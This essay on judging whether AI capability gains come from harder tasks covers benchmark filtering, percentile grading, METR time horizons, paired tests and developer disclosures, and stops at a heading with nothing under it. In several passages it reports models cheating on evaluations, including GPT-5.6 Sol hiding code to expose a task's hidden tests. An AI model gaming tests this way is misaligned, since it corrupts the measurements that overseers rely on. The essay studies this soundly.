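In PostTrainBench Lite, the agent has five hours to improve a small base model's score on one of four tests, which cover mathematics competitions, school mathematics, programming and the use of software tools. There are three base models, which makes 12 combinations of model and test. The agent scores 0 if its model is no better than the base model and 1 if it matches or beats a post-trained reference version. OpenAI took the 12 combinations from the larger PostTrainBench and halved the time limit from ten hours, which probably makes each one harder.

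OpenAI also reports that Sol and Terra choose training data and run experiments better than GPT-5.5, but often fall back on a narrow set of strategies and don't reliably design a full training recipe across different base models and goals. An 11.5-point gain could come from carrying out one familiar recipe more carefully.

### What the index averages

OpenAI doesn't explain on the launch page how it weights the parts of the index, but the index can't be a plain average. The four evaluations in the table average 30.2% for GPT-5.5 and 47.3% for Sol, well below the published index scores of 41.7% and 57.9%. The table omits the fifth evaluation, a set of machine learning competitions. For a plain average of all five to match the published scores, Luna would need 105% on the competitions and Sol about 100%. The competition score can't exceed 100%, so OpenAI must weight the parts unequally, rescale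 some of them or include something else.

Luna scores lower than GPT-5.5 on kernels, training speed and post-training, and less than one point higher on debugging, yet it is 0.2 points ahead on the index. On an unweighted average of the four listed evaluations, it would be four points behind. The other evaluations in the index, or the weights it uses, are enough to reverse the order of these two models.

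Sol clearly ranks above GPT-5.5, because it scores higher on all four listed evaluations. The size of the gain could vary widely depending on how the evaluations are weighted. A plain average gives 17.2 points, close to the published 16.2, but an index made up mostly of kernel writing would give nearly 32, and one made up mostly of NanoGPT would give 7.

In *GPT-5.6*, a commentary on the July system card, the blogger thezvi saw incremental but clear improvements on every part, about what one would expect from the model's version number. He also noted that OpenAI keeps changing the benchmarks. Without earlier results on this suite for other generations, readers have little to compare the 16.2 points with.

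OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, has no self-improvement section in its score tables and gives no index for the model. In the system card, OpenAI describes Astra's kernel results as strong and says that Astra outperforms Sol on NanoGPT, with the scores shown in charts. OpenAI also cautions that the NanoGPT task uses a small training setup and doesn't test whether a model could plan and run the training of a frontier model.

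### Replacing tasks in MLE-Bench Revised

The competitions in the suite are from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate machine learning model for a given dataset. The original MLE-Bench, from 2024, had 75 competitions. For MLE-Bench Revised, which has 72 problems, OpenAI kept the "highest-signal tasks" from the original and replaced saturated or low-signal tasks with new problems from 2025 and 2026.

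This is the clearest difficulty filter in the suite, since it removes saturated tasks. OpenAI doesn't define "signal", but the word usually refers to how well a task separates models. If OpenAI means that, the filter resembles the pass-rate band described earlier, and gains should tend to be larger on the revised set than on the original. Some of the retained tasks may also have separated the earlier models partly by luck, and those tasks would separate later models less well.

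The cards don't report how many of the original problems remain as anchor tasks, which ones they are, or how each model did on them. Other changes also make the two versions harder to link. Agents may now submit up to three solutions, see their score on the test data each time, and improve on it, so even an unchanged problem is easier than before.

OpenAI also grades the results in an unusual way, scoring each agent by its percentile rank among a collection of good solutions to the same problem. It generates these reference solutions beforehand, using a system with a lot of extra computing power. The same improvement in accuracy can therefore produce different score gains, depending on how the reference solutions are spread. If their accuracies are spread evenly between 90% and 92%, an agent that improves from 90.5% to 91% accuracy moves from the 25th percentile to the 50th, a gain of 25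 points. If they are spread evenly between 80% and 92%, the same improvement moves the agent from about the 88th percentile to the 92nd, a gain of about 4 points.

A percentile score also depends on how strong the reference solutions are. If OpenAI generated them again with a stronger model, every older agent's score would fall. Scores of successive models are comparable only if the reference solutions stay the same, and the card doesn't say whether they will.

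OpenAI describes the revised version as closer to saturation than the original but more informative. Both can be true, because a benchmark with a high average score can still show clear differences between models if its problems have little noise. With a high average, though, the next gains will probably be small.

### When the older model's score changes

Sol's results in cybersecurity, where OpenAI and outside testers publish more detail, show why a comparison with a newer model should use the older model's score on the current version of a set. Irregular, a security company, tests OpenAI's models on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges in which a model has to find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware. The July system card reports that Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges, or 9.6%. The Astra card reports that Sol solved 34 of 226, or 15.0%, and Astra solved 86.

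Astra's gain over Sol is 23 points when both models are scored on 226 challenges, but 28 points if Sol's score is taken from the July card. OpenAI published the correct comparison, but only readers of both cards would notice that Sol's score had changed. OpenAI warns in the July card that it tests recent versions of earlier models, so their scores may differ slightly from previously published ones.

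How cheating is graded can change a result far more. METR uses software tasks to measure a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person needs. According to METR, as quoted by thezvi, Sol's time horizon was about 11.3 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. Leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

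Leaving attempts out is also a form of task selection. It left METR with no data on several long tasks, which matter most for a model with a long time horizon. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

OpenAI's PostTrainBench Lite has the same problem on a smaller scale. An AI judge gives a score of zero to any attempt in which it detects an invalid strategy, such as training on the test questions. If the newer model cheats more often than the older one, this rule reduces the gain, but any cheating the judge misses can increase it. The number of attempts scored zero for cheating would show whether cheating matters for the 11.5-point gain.

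### Anthropic's small steps on a hard subset

Results on Anthropic's hard subset of SWE-bench Verified contrast with OpenAI's large gains, although the subset tests software engineering, not AI research. Its newer version has 45 problems, the same number that OpenAI's annotators expected to take a person more than an hour, so Anthropic presumably selected the problems using those time estimates.

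From Claude Opus 4.1 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the score on the coding subset rose by only the doubtful 1.5 points discussed earlier, while scores on the advanced tests in Anthropic's compiler task rose much more. In log-odds, the gain was 0.06 on the coding subset and 1.54 on the compiler tests. The coding subset alone would suggest that Anthropic's models had almost stopped improving on hard tasks. Floors and ceilings on an otherwise uniform improvement can't explain a difference this large, at least if all the tasks are sound.

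Part of the explanation may be that many of the 45 coding tasks are faulty. Tasks that take a person longer are more likely to be among the 138 that OpenAI later audited, 59% of which had faults. If all 45 were audited and had faults at that rate, about 27 would be faulty and 18 sound, fewer than the 20.4 that Sonnet 4.5 solved on average. If only half were audited and the rest were sound, about 32 would be sound, and Sonnet 4.5 would have solved up to two thirds of those.

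So the small gain could mean that progress was slow, or that the models had already solved most of the tasks that can be solved fairly. The gain is also harder to interpret because the comparison is between an Opus model and a Sonnet model, and Sonnet is Anthropic's smaller and cheaper line. A Sonnet model that matches the previous Opus is an improvement, even if the best score barely rises.

A score threshold on this subset would have been a poor warning sign for AI research ability. A model could become much better at research and still score under 50% because the remaining tasks were faulty. The compiler task left more room for scores to rise, since Claude Opus 4.6 failed about a third of the task's complex tests in 2026.

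### Success on researchers' own tasks

In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI also studied ordinary work, using tasks that its researchers gave to coding agents between January and July 2026. An AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded at each task, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably need to do them. Success rates generally rose in several of these groups.

Researchers selected these tasks by choosing what to delegate to the models, and their choices changed as the models did. OpenAI reports that they delegated more long and high-level tasks over the year. The tasks weren't built to test a model, so no one filtered them to keep only those that a named model had failed.

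The separate groups matter because the overall success rate can fall even when agents get better at both short and long tasks. Suppose that in January 80% of the delegated tasks are short, with a success rate of 80%, and the other 20% are long, with a success rate of 30%. The overall rate is 70%. By July the success rates have risen to 85% for short tasks and 40% for long ones, but 60% of the tasks are now long, so the overall rate has fallen to 58%.

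Grouping tasks by length doesn't fully solve the problem, because the four-hour tasks that researchers delegate in July may be less routine than those they delegated in January. If so, the rise in success rates understates the agents' improvement. The rise could also overstate the improvement if researchers have learned to delegate only the tasks agents do well, or have become better at writing instructions.

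The analysis leaves out tasks whose outcome was unclear, which can also raise the recorded success rate when agents haven't improved. Suppose agents succeed at 60 of every 100 tasks throughout the year. In January the classifier can confirm 30 of the successes and 30 of the 40 failures, so the recorded rate is 50%. If researchers later keep better records and the classifier can confirm 50 of the successes and the same 30 failures, the recorded rate becomes 62.5%. Publishing the number of unclear outcomes for each month would let readers check for this.

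Success also means less here than in a benchmark, where the agent works alone. OpenAI found that, over the previous six months, a person had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take someone four to eight hours. If agents succeeded at 60% of such tasks, for instance, they did fewer than 30% without help. Some interventions may have been unnecessary, so agents might have succeeded at more of the tasks if left alone.

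OpenAI claims to have built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The need for frequent steering is consistent with this definition, but the claim doesn't imply that the system can do several days' worth of a researcher's work alone. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue, and high-level planning makes up very little of what the agents write.

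The same report gives much larger figures for how much agents are used. By mid-August 2026, agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in OpenAI's research organisation. The number of experiments per active researcher was the highest since records began in January 2025, though available computing power had also grown a great deal. OpenAI warns that the parts of research hardest to automate will increasingly limit progress. An agent can therefore double the amount of code a team writes without doubling the pace of its research.

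### Research that no script can grade

All five parts of OpenAI's suite have a result that a program or another model can check, which excludes deciding which hypothesis to test or when to give up on an approach. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested these decisions directly with "shadow evaluations". They take the central question of a research paper that isn't yet public, ask an agent to answer it, and have the paper's own authors review the result as they would a conference submission.

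The two papers they used had been submitted to NeurIPS, a major AI conference. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use, separate GPU credits and full access to the web. It had to write a paper good enough for a top conference. It couldn't look up the original findings because they hadn't been published.

The agents did all the engineering without human help, but both papers were clearly rejected. One scored 2 overall and the other 1, on a scale of 1 to 6. The highest mark in any category was 3 out of 4, for the first paper's originality. The reviewers found the choice of data and experiments unprincipled, the writing dense and the conclusions unsupported by the evidence.

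Kirgis and colleagues also examined the agents' records to see where the work went wrong. The agents understood the questions and proposed directions much like those of the original authors. They then tested their ideas on small datasets they had assembled by hand or generated, and presented the resulting weak negative findings as important. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours and made no fundamental change of direction after that. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, even though the instructions encouraged them to use it.

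The agents had to send their drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance across dozens of rounds of revision. These reviewers raised many of the problems that human reviewers found later, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing results instead of designing the better experiments they needed.

Debugging tests little of this, because someone has already noticed that the experiment is failing and the model has to find out why. In the shadow evaluations, the agent had to recognise for itself that its working code was answering the question badly. Sol's 18-point gain in debugging is good evidence that it can take over more of a researcher's engineering, but it doesn't show how much better Sol would do on the non-engineering part of the work.

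Kirgis and colleagues did test Sol on one of the two questions, using OpenAI's Codex scaffold and the same limits on time and money. Nearly all the same failures occurred, which makes it less likely that the first scaffold or a peculiarity of Claude caused them. This test provides little evidence about the difference between Sol and Opus 4.8, and none about a gain over GPT-5.5, on which they did not run the full test. The experiments also predate Astra.

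The main objections concern the reviewers and the number of papers. The authors who reviewed the work knew that an AI had written it and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this and have released the material for the paper that is now public so that other experts can judge it. Ordinary blind review would have avoided the bias but is unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same submissions, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. Low scores from two confident experts are stronger evidence than a single blind rejection, although two papers can't represent AI research as a whole.

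Measuring a score gain this way would be difficult. One of the two papers became public after the experiments, so a later model may have seen the answer in training or could find it on the web. Kirgis and colleagues can use new unpublished papers for each new model, but then the questions also change between generations. To separate the effect of the new model from that of the new questions, they would have to run the older model on the new questions and ask the authors to spend days reviewing its papers too.

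## How can one tell whether a gain came from harder tasks?

Two new models each score 60% on a set of 100 tasks, ten points more than their common predecessor. The predecessor always solved 40 of the tasks, solved another 20 about half the time and never solved the other 40. The first new model matches it on the first 60 tasks and also solves ten of the 40 that the predecessor never solved. The second solves none of those 40, but it always solves the 20 that the predecessor solved about half the time. Its improvement is a reliability gain, a rise in score that comes from more consistently solving tasks the older model solved only sometimes.

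A single attempt per task is not enough to tell whether a gain came from harder tasks, even if the evaluator publishes task-level results (each model's outcome on each task). In one run, the predecessor fails about ten of the 20 uncertain tasks by chance, and the second new model passes all ten. A reader comparing the results would see ten tasks go from fail to pass and none from pass to fail, just as if the model had solved ten tasks that the predecessor was unable to solve. The first new model does solve harder tasks but is still uncertain on the 20, so about 15 tasks would go from fail to pass and five from pass to fail.

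Repeated attempts do separate them. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, averaged over the tasks. Its counterpart is the chance that all *k* attempts succeed. If a task's pass rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the two are

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ and *p*ᵏ.

With five attempts per task, the three models would look like this on average:

| Model | Score | Solved at least once in five | Solved all five times |
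|---|---|---|---|
| Predecessor | 50% | 59.4% | 40.6% |
| First new model | 60% | 69.4% | 50.6% |
| Second new model | 60% | 60.0% | 60.0% |

The first model gains ten points in both of the last two columns. The second gains less than one point in pass@5 and more than 19 in the share solved every time.

An evaluator who makes more than *k* attempts can use all of them by counting groups of *k* attempts. For example, six attempts contain 20 different groups of three. If two of the six attempts succeeded, 16 of those groups include at least one success, so the estimate of pass@3 is 80%. None of the groups consists only of successes.

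Reliability gains can be large on real tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, among tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. If its pass rate on the last third averaged 50%, a successor could raise the score on these tasks from 50% to 67% without solving any that GPT-5 never solved.

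### How many newly solved tasks would chance produce?

Some tasks will look newly solved even if nothing has improved, as Xu and colleagues found when they reran an unchanged model on mathematics problems. This happens because a model can fail every attempt at a task it occasionally solves. If a model has a 10% chance of solving each of 20 tasks on any one attempt, it will fail all five attempts on about 12 of them. In a second round of five attempts, it will solve about five of those 12 at least once.

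An evaluator can measure this effect by giving the older model a second round of attempts and counting the tasks it solves after failing them in the first round. The newer model's count is evidence of new ability only if it is clearly higher than the older model's.

An evaluator can also test one task at a time. Suppose the older model fails all five of its attempts and the newer model succeeds in some of its five. If both had the same pass rate, the successes would be equally likely to fall on any of the ten attempts. The probability that the newer model would have all of them is 50% for one success, 22% for two, 8% for three and 2.4% for four. The newer model therefore needs at least four successes in five for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. An evaluator who runs this test on 40 tasks should set a stricter level, because 40 tests at 5% can produce as many as two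 false positives on average.

### Thirty-two bugs out of 41

On OpenAI's debugging evaluation, Astra's score corresponds to 32 of 41 bugs and Sol's to 28. A common way to express the uncertainty in such a score is the 95% Wilson interval. It contains every true pass rate *p* that lies close enough to the observed share:

|32/41 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/41).

The interval is about 63% to 88% for Astra and about 53% to 80% for Sol. Both intervals assume that the 41 bugs are a random sample of the research bugs OpenAI could have chosen.

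The large overlap between the two intervals is a poor test of whether Astra is better, because both models attempted the same bugs and an unusually hard selection would have lowered both scores. A paired comparison removes this shared effect by counting only the bugs that one model solved and the other failed. The exact McNemar test then gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if each of those bugs were equally likely to be solved by either model.

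| Bugs only the newer model solved | Bugs only the older model solved | Net gain | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0.22 |
| 12 | 8 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0 | 8 | 0.008 |
| 12 | 4 | 8 | 0.08 |

The first three rows fit Astra's gain of four bugs, and none comes near the 5% level. The smallest result that reaches it is six bugs won and none lost. The last two rows are close to the earlier gain of about seven and a half bugs from GPT-5.5 to Sol. Whether that gain could easily be chance depends on how many bugs Sol failed that GPT-5.5 had solved, which the averages don't show.

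Forty-one tasks are too few to detect a modest improvement reliably, so a high probability in the table doesn't mean that Astra is no better than Sol. In a note on the limits of its own measurements, METR (2026) likewise sees little sense in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last one. It takes this view even though the error bars for a comparison are somewhat smaller than those for each model alone, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks.

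McNemar's test uses one outcome per model on each task. If the models attempt each task several times, an evaluator can instead compare their pass rates on each task and check the difference with the shuffling test described earlier.

Even a convincing result would show only that the newer model does better on these bugs, not whether the extra ones it solved had taken researchers hours or days. To tell whether the gain came from harder tasks, one has to put the tasks on a scale of difficulty, and there are three common ways to do this.

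### Scores by length of task

The simplest way is to group tasks by how long they take people and report a score for each group. In November 2026, OpenAI published such figures for the tasks its researchers give to coding agents. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

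The gains are almost equal in points (23 and 22), but in log-odds, which account for the lower starting score, the longer tasks improved more (1.28 against 1.05). By October, agents also scored higher on the four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had on the two-to-four-hour tasks in March. On its face, this is good evidence of progress on longer tasks, which a single average couldn't have shown.

However, researchers may delegate different tasks over time, even among tasks that take humans about the same time. OpenAI reports success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code that serves models to users. Suppose those rates applied within one band of human time that contained only these two kinds of task. If monitoring grew from 20% of the tasks to 60%, the band's success rate would rise from 36% to 57% with no improvement in the agents. That gain would be about as large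 as the reported ones, though there is no sign that a shift this large happened.

A fixed set of tasks avoids that problem, but the longest bands usually contain very few tasks. With 31 tasks in a band, a score near 50% has a 95% interval of about 17 points in either direction, so most gains between generations would be too small to distinguish from sampling error.

### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, combines the results at all lengths, so it needs fewer tasks in each band. METR makes six attempts at each task and fits the logistic curve described earlier, with human time in place of difficulty:

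log-odds of success = *α* − *β* × log₂(human time).

A more capable model has a higher *α*. The curve crosses 50% where the right-hand side is zero, which is where log₂(human time) equals *α*/*β*.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) puts the average *β* on its original tasks at roughly 0.6, which means that each doubling of a task's length divides the odds of success by about 1.8. We can use this to convert between horizons and scores. A model with twice its predecessor's horizon should succeed about 65% of the time on tasks that the predecessor solved half the time. The length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time is about a fifth of its 50% horizon.

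Human time doesn't depend on the models, so evaluators can add longer tasks as models improve and keep the same scale. But the horizon can grow without newly solved tasks, because the curve is fitted to pass rates. The imagined successor to GPT-5 that only became more reliable would also get a longer horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes.

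The scale also depends on human time being a good predictor of failure. METR drops a benchmark from its main analysis if *β* is below 0.25 for more than half the models. At that value, a task 16 times as long has only 2.7 times the odds of failure. Price can fail as a substitute for human time, though it should track engineers' hours. METR notes that OpenAI found no correlation between what a freelance software job paid and a model's success at it.

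METR has had few tasks at the upper end, where the newest models are. METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. It had measured human times for only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. The enlargement still lowered the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

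The next generation largely undid this improvement. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR needs both tasks a model can do and tasks it can't, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest problems in the suite. Its estimate was twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, but it failed so few of the hardest tasks that it is hard to tell how much of the difference is real. METR now marks any value above 16 hours on this suite as unreliable.

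Errors in the human times matter too. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts only, so successes at two and eight hours give a task length of four hours. In March, METR (2026) found by one approach that correcting for noise in these lengths could shorten the 50% horizons of the best models by about 30%, though it couldn't rule out anything from no change to 60%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts instead raised horizons by 28% to 47%. In the same analysis, the doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that makes every task look too long affects all models alike and mostly cancels when one compares them. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, the resulting bias might not cancel, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this.

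Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, question whether the same proportional increase in human time always means the same increase in difficulty. They reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and 26 models, estimating from the data how difficulty for AI rises with human time instead of assuming a straight line on the log scale. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, and rose almost steadily outside that range. A model whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both increases are tenfold. Their curves also predicted held-out results better than METR's. The nearly flat range affects older models most, since the horizons of recent ones are measured in hours.

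Cheating can matter more than all of this. METR's time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3, 71 or more than 270 hours, depending on how cheating attempts were scored. In one case, METR saw the model hide code in its intermediate submissions to expose a task's hidden tests. The range from 11.3 to 270 hours spans more than four and a half doublings, or about a year and a half of progress if horizons double every four months. Even the lowest estimate has an interval of 5 to 40 hours, which is three doublings wide. These figures are of little use for judging the gain from one model generation to the next.

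A horizon also describes only the kind of task in the suite. METR's tasks are self-contained and can be graded by a program. On OpenAI's internal research tasks, agents succeeded less than half the time when the task was two to four hours long, which implies a 50% horizon of perhaps three hours or less. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such data that benchmark horizons greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete, and that the gap is growing. The two kinds of data aren't strictly comparable, since OpenAI's tasks depend on context that METR's were designed not to need. Still, a gain in METR hours can't be treated as an equal gain in hours of research.

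METR has started to address the shortage of long tasks and their narrowness. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), presents evidence on abilities relevant to AI research. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found models weaker at judgment than at coding. Models also designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful. The lengths of the new tasks are again estimates, so the uncertainty about how long tasks take humans will probably grow as the suite gets harder.

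### Difficulty estimated from the models' own results

Item response models, the statistical models behind the logistic curve, estimate the difficulty of every task and the ability of every AI model together, from a table of which models solved which tasks. They don't need data on how long the tasks take humans.

The scale has no natural zero. As Sun and colleagues point out for their ratings, adding the same amount to every value changes no prediction. Two versions of an evaluation, fitted separately, will therefore have scales that don't line up, and anchor tasks connect them. Suppose the anchors have an average difficulty of 1.0 on the old scale and −0.5 on the new one. The tasks haven't changed, so one adds 1.5 to every value on the new scale to convert it to the old one. If the older model's ability was 1.6 on the old scale and the newer model's is 0.8 on the new one, the newer model's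 ability is 2.3 on the old scale, a gain of 0.7 units. That gain would raise a pass rate of 50% to 67%.

The calculation fails if the anchors have become easier for some other reason. If their solutions had leaked into training data and their difficulty on the new scale were estimated at −1.0, the same calculation would give a gain of 1.2 units instead of 0.7.

A more basic weakness of this method is that, when every task has the same slope, the estimate of a model's ability depends only on how many tasks it solved, not which ones. The two new models at the start of this section both averaged 60 out of 100 on the same tasks, so they would get the same ability estimate. To tell them apart, one has to check the task-level results to see whether either model did better on the hardest tasks than its estimated ability predicts.

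The method also cannot estimate the difficulty of a task that every earlier model failed. It can give only a lower bound until some model solves the task. These tasks matter most for showing new ability. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 papers on more efficient evaluation, describes a related problem. Methods that rely on earlier models' responses, including item response models, may lose much of their advantage when new models are far stronger, and choosing tasks at random can then work about as well.

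The best-known index of this kind is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which applies the method of Ho and colleagues to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks and works out their relative difficulty from models tested on several of them, so these shared models serve as anchors. It also keeps old, saturated benchmarks so that the index can extend back to weaker models. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and the scale has no maximum.

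Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives Astra 166 points, Claude Fable 5.1 164 and Sol 162. Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so Astra's four-point lead over Sol is worth between three and four months of progress. The uncertainty isn't negligible on this scale, since the 90% intervals for two earlier OpenAI models, o1 and o3, are each about three points wide. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, describes a newer version of the index that has better-founded uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models.

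A single scale doesn't show where a gain took place. On separate indices, Astra scores 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 is ahead with 167. Because the index uses each benchmark's average score, it can't show whether a model improved on the hard tasks within a benchmark or just became more reliable on the easier ones.

The index does help with a different question, whether progress is speeding up. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* describes a METR report on Anthropic that found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. Comparing slopes assumes that a point near the top of the scale represents as much improvement as a point lower down. That equivalence comes from the fitted curves, and nobody has measured it independently.

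### Does anything besides length predict failure?

If certain features made a task hard for models, a reader could check the newly solved tasks for those features. One analysis of METR's data looked for such features and found very little.

The analyst had GPT-5.4 enter each task's environment and judge about 25 mostly yes-or-no features, such as whether an agent can easily check its own score, improve its solution in small steps, or succeed by combining approaches it already knows. The analyst then took four strong models, two from Anthropic and two from OpenAI, and calculated how far their success rate on each task differed from the rate their time-horizon curves predict. A task on which they do worse than predicted is harder for them than its length suggests.

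Before the full analysis, the analyst named three features as the most promising. Their effects were small and uncertain, and one was the opposite of what was expected. In the longer list of features, only reliance on known approaches was statistically significant, and only barely, on one of the measures.

This is weak evidence that such features don't matter. METR's tasks are all software tasks that a program can grade, so they vary less than research does, and a feature that nearly every task shares can't predict much. The analyst checked only some of GPT-5.4's judgments. METR also gives zero to runs in which a model cheats, even if it could have solved the task honestly. But for now, no checklist of task features can replace results from repeated attempts.

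### Fourteen requirements

All-or-nothing grading can make a gradual improvement look like a sudden one. One researcher showed this by giving 12 OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, three attempts each at the same research experiment.

The experiment comes from a 2018 paper on debate as a way to make AI safe. A small image classifier, the judge, has to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. Two players take turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one, and both choose their moves by searching through possible continuations of the game. A model has to write the code for the judge and the debate. The researcher listed 14 requirements that a correct version must meet and counted how many each attempt met.

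When each attempt was judged as a whole, almost all failed before GPT-5, and most succeeded from GPT-5 on. But the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5, which could define the classifier but failed at other parts, such as training it on a few pixels. With o1, one attempt in three contained a working search and debate. GPT-4.1 and o3 wrote code that looked mostly correct but had subtle errors. All three of GPT-5.6's attempts largely reproduced the experiment.

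Arithmetic explains the jump. If a model meets each of 14 requirements independently with probability *q*, it meets all of them with probability *q*¹⁴. When *q* is 80%, about 4% of attempts meet all 14. That rises to 23% when *q* is 90% and 49% when *q* is 95%. Real requirements aren't independent, but the pattern is similar whenever a task needs many things to go right.

A newly solved task can therefore be the last small step in a long improvement, and models can improve on a hard subset for several generations while still scoring zero on it. This evidence comes from one experiment and one person's list of requirements, so it can't show how common the pattern is. The experiment had also been public for years, and later models may have seen more code for it in training.

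Counting requirements can also mislead, because code can meet most of the 14 and still produce a worthless experiment. Some of the later attempts came close but lacked a minus sign on the false player's turns, which turned the contest into a cooperative game.

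## What would developers have to disclose for readers to judge a gain?

Repeated attempts and difficulty scales can show whether a gain came from harder tasks, but readers can't use them if the developer publishes only two averages. Eight disclosures would give readers most of what they need. The table ranks them by how useful each is to readers relative to how much it reveals about the developer's tasks and methods. The ranking is a judgement, especially in the lower half.

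| Rank | What to disclose | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The older model's score on the final set, from a rerun with the same tools and budget | Do the scores differ because of the models or because of the tests? |
| 2 | The models that took part in selecting tasks, and their attempts per task | Did the selection handicap one of the models? |
| 3 | The filter rule and its date | What does "hard" mean, and did the developer decide that before seeing the results? |
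| 4 | Task-level results under anonymous task numbers | Which tasks did the newer model win or lose, and could that be chance? |
| 5 | Scores and task counts by difficulty band | Did the gain come from harder tasks? |
| 6 | The estimated share of broken tasks | What would a perfect model score? |
| 7 | Changes since the last version, and scores on anchor tasks | Can readers compare this score with earlier ones? |
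| 8 | Task counts before and after filtering | How severe was the filter? |

Developers would first have to disclose the older model's score when rerun on the new test. Without that score, the gain may only reflect a difference between the two tests, and developers can publish this single number without revealing anything about the tasks. Both models need the same tools and budget, because these can change a score as much as a new model does. For example, Claude Opus 4.5's automatic score on CORE-Bench Hard rose from 42% to 78% when the scaffold was changed.

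A developer can name the models it used to select tasks in one sentence, such as "we kept bugs that the older model failed four times out of four". The number of attempts lets readers estimate how many bugs were kept because the model failed them by chance. If the developer filtered with an unreleased model, it can withhold the name and say whether that model shares a base with either model being compared.

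Readers need to know when the developer set the filtering rule, because a developer can apply several filters after both models have run and report the most flattering result. In the earlier example of 100 invented tasks, different filters gave gains of 10 to 30 points for the same two models. Writing down the rule before testing the newer model prevents the developer from choosing a filter based on the gain it produces.

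Task-level results would rank first if information were the only criterion, because readers could use them to count newly solved tasks, run paired tests and, if each row had a difficulty label, calculate scores by band. Designers of school examinations have long relied on such data. For 41 bugs, with two models making five attempts at each, the results are 410 passes and failures, which fit on a page. Task-level results rank fourth because they expose slightly more than a single number does, though a row that reads "task 17, 0 of 5, 3 of 5" reveals nothing about the bug.

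An estimate of how many tasks are broken exposes little, but it requires an audit, so a developer may not have one to disclose. A list of changes matters only if the task set has changed since the last version. Task counts come last because they reveal the least by themselves, but they do show how selective a developer was. Keeping 41 of 50 candidate bugs is far less selective than keeping 41 of 4,000.

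### Two five-point gains

Suppose developers A and B each report that their newest model scores 45% on 100 hard research tasks, up from 40% for its predecessor. Both ran five attempts per task. They then publish the figures below.

| Disclosure | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Published scores | 40% to 45% | 40% to 45% |
| Older model rerun on the current set | 40% | 44% |
| 50 tasks of four to eight hours, after the rerun | 70% to 70% | 78% to 80% |
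| 50 tasks of more than eight hours, after the rerun | 10% to 20% | 10% to 10% |
| Newly solved tasks | 9 | 2 |
| Tasks the older model solves only in a second round of attempts | 2 | 2 |
| Broken tasks, all longer than eight hours | 20 | 0 |

B took its older score from the previous version of the set, and the rerun removes four of the five points of gain. The remaining point comes from the shorter tasks. B's newer model also solved no more new tasks than the older model did when it tried again, so there is no sign of new ability.

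A's gain comes entirely from tasks that take more than eight hours. Twenty of those 50 tasks are broken, and the score on the 30 solvable ones doubled from about 17% to 33%. The headline figure therefore understates A's progress on long tasks. It also makes B's progress look larger than it was on all tasks.

### What developers and evaluators publish now

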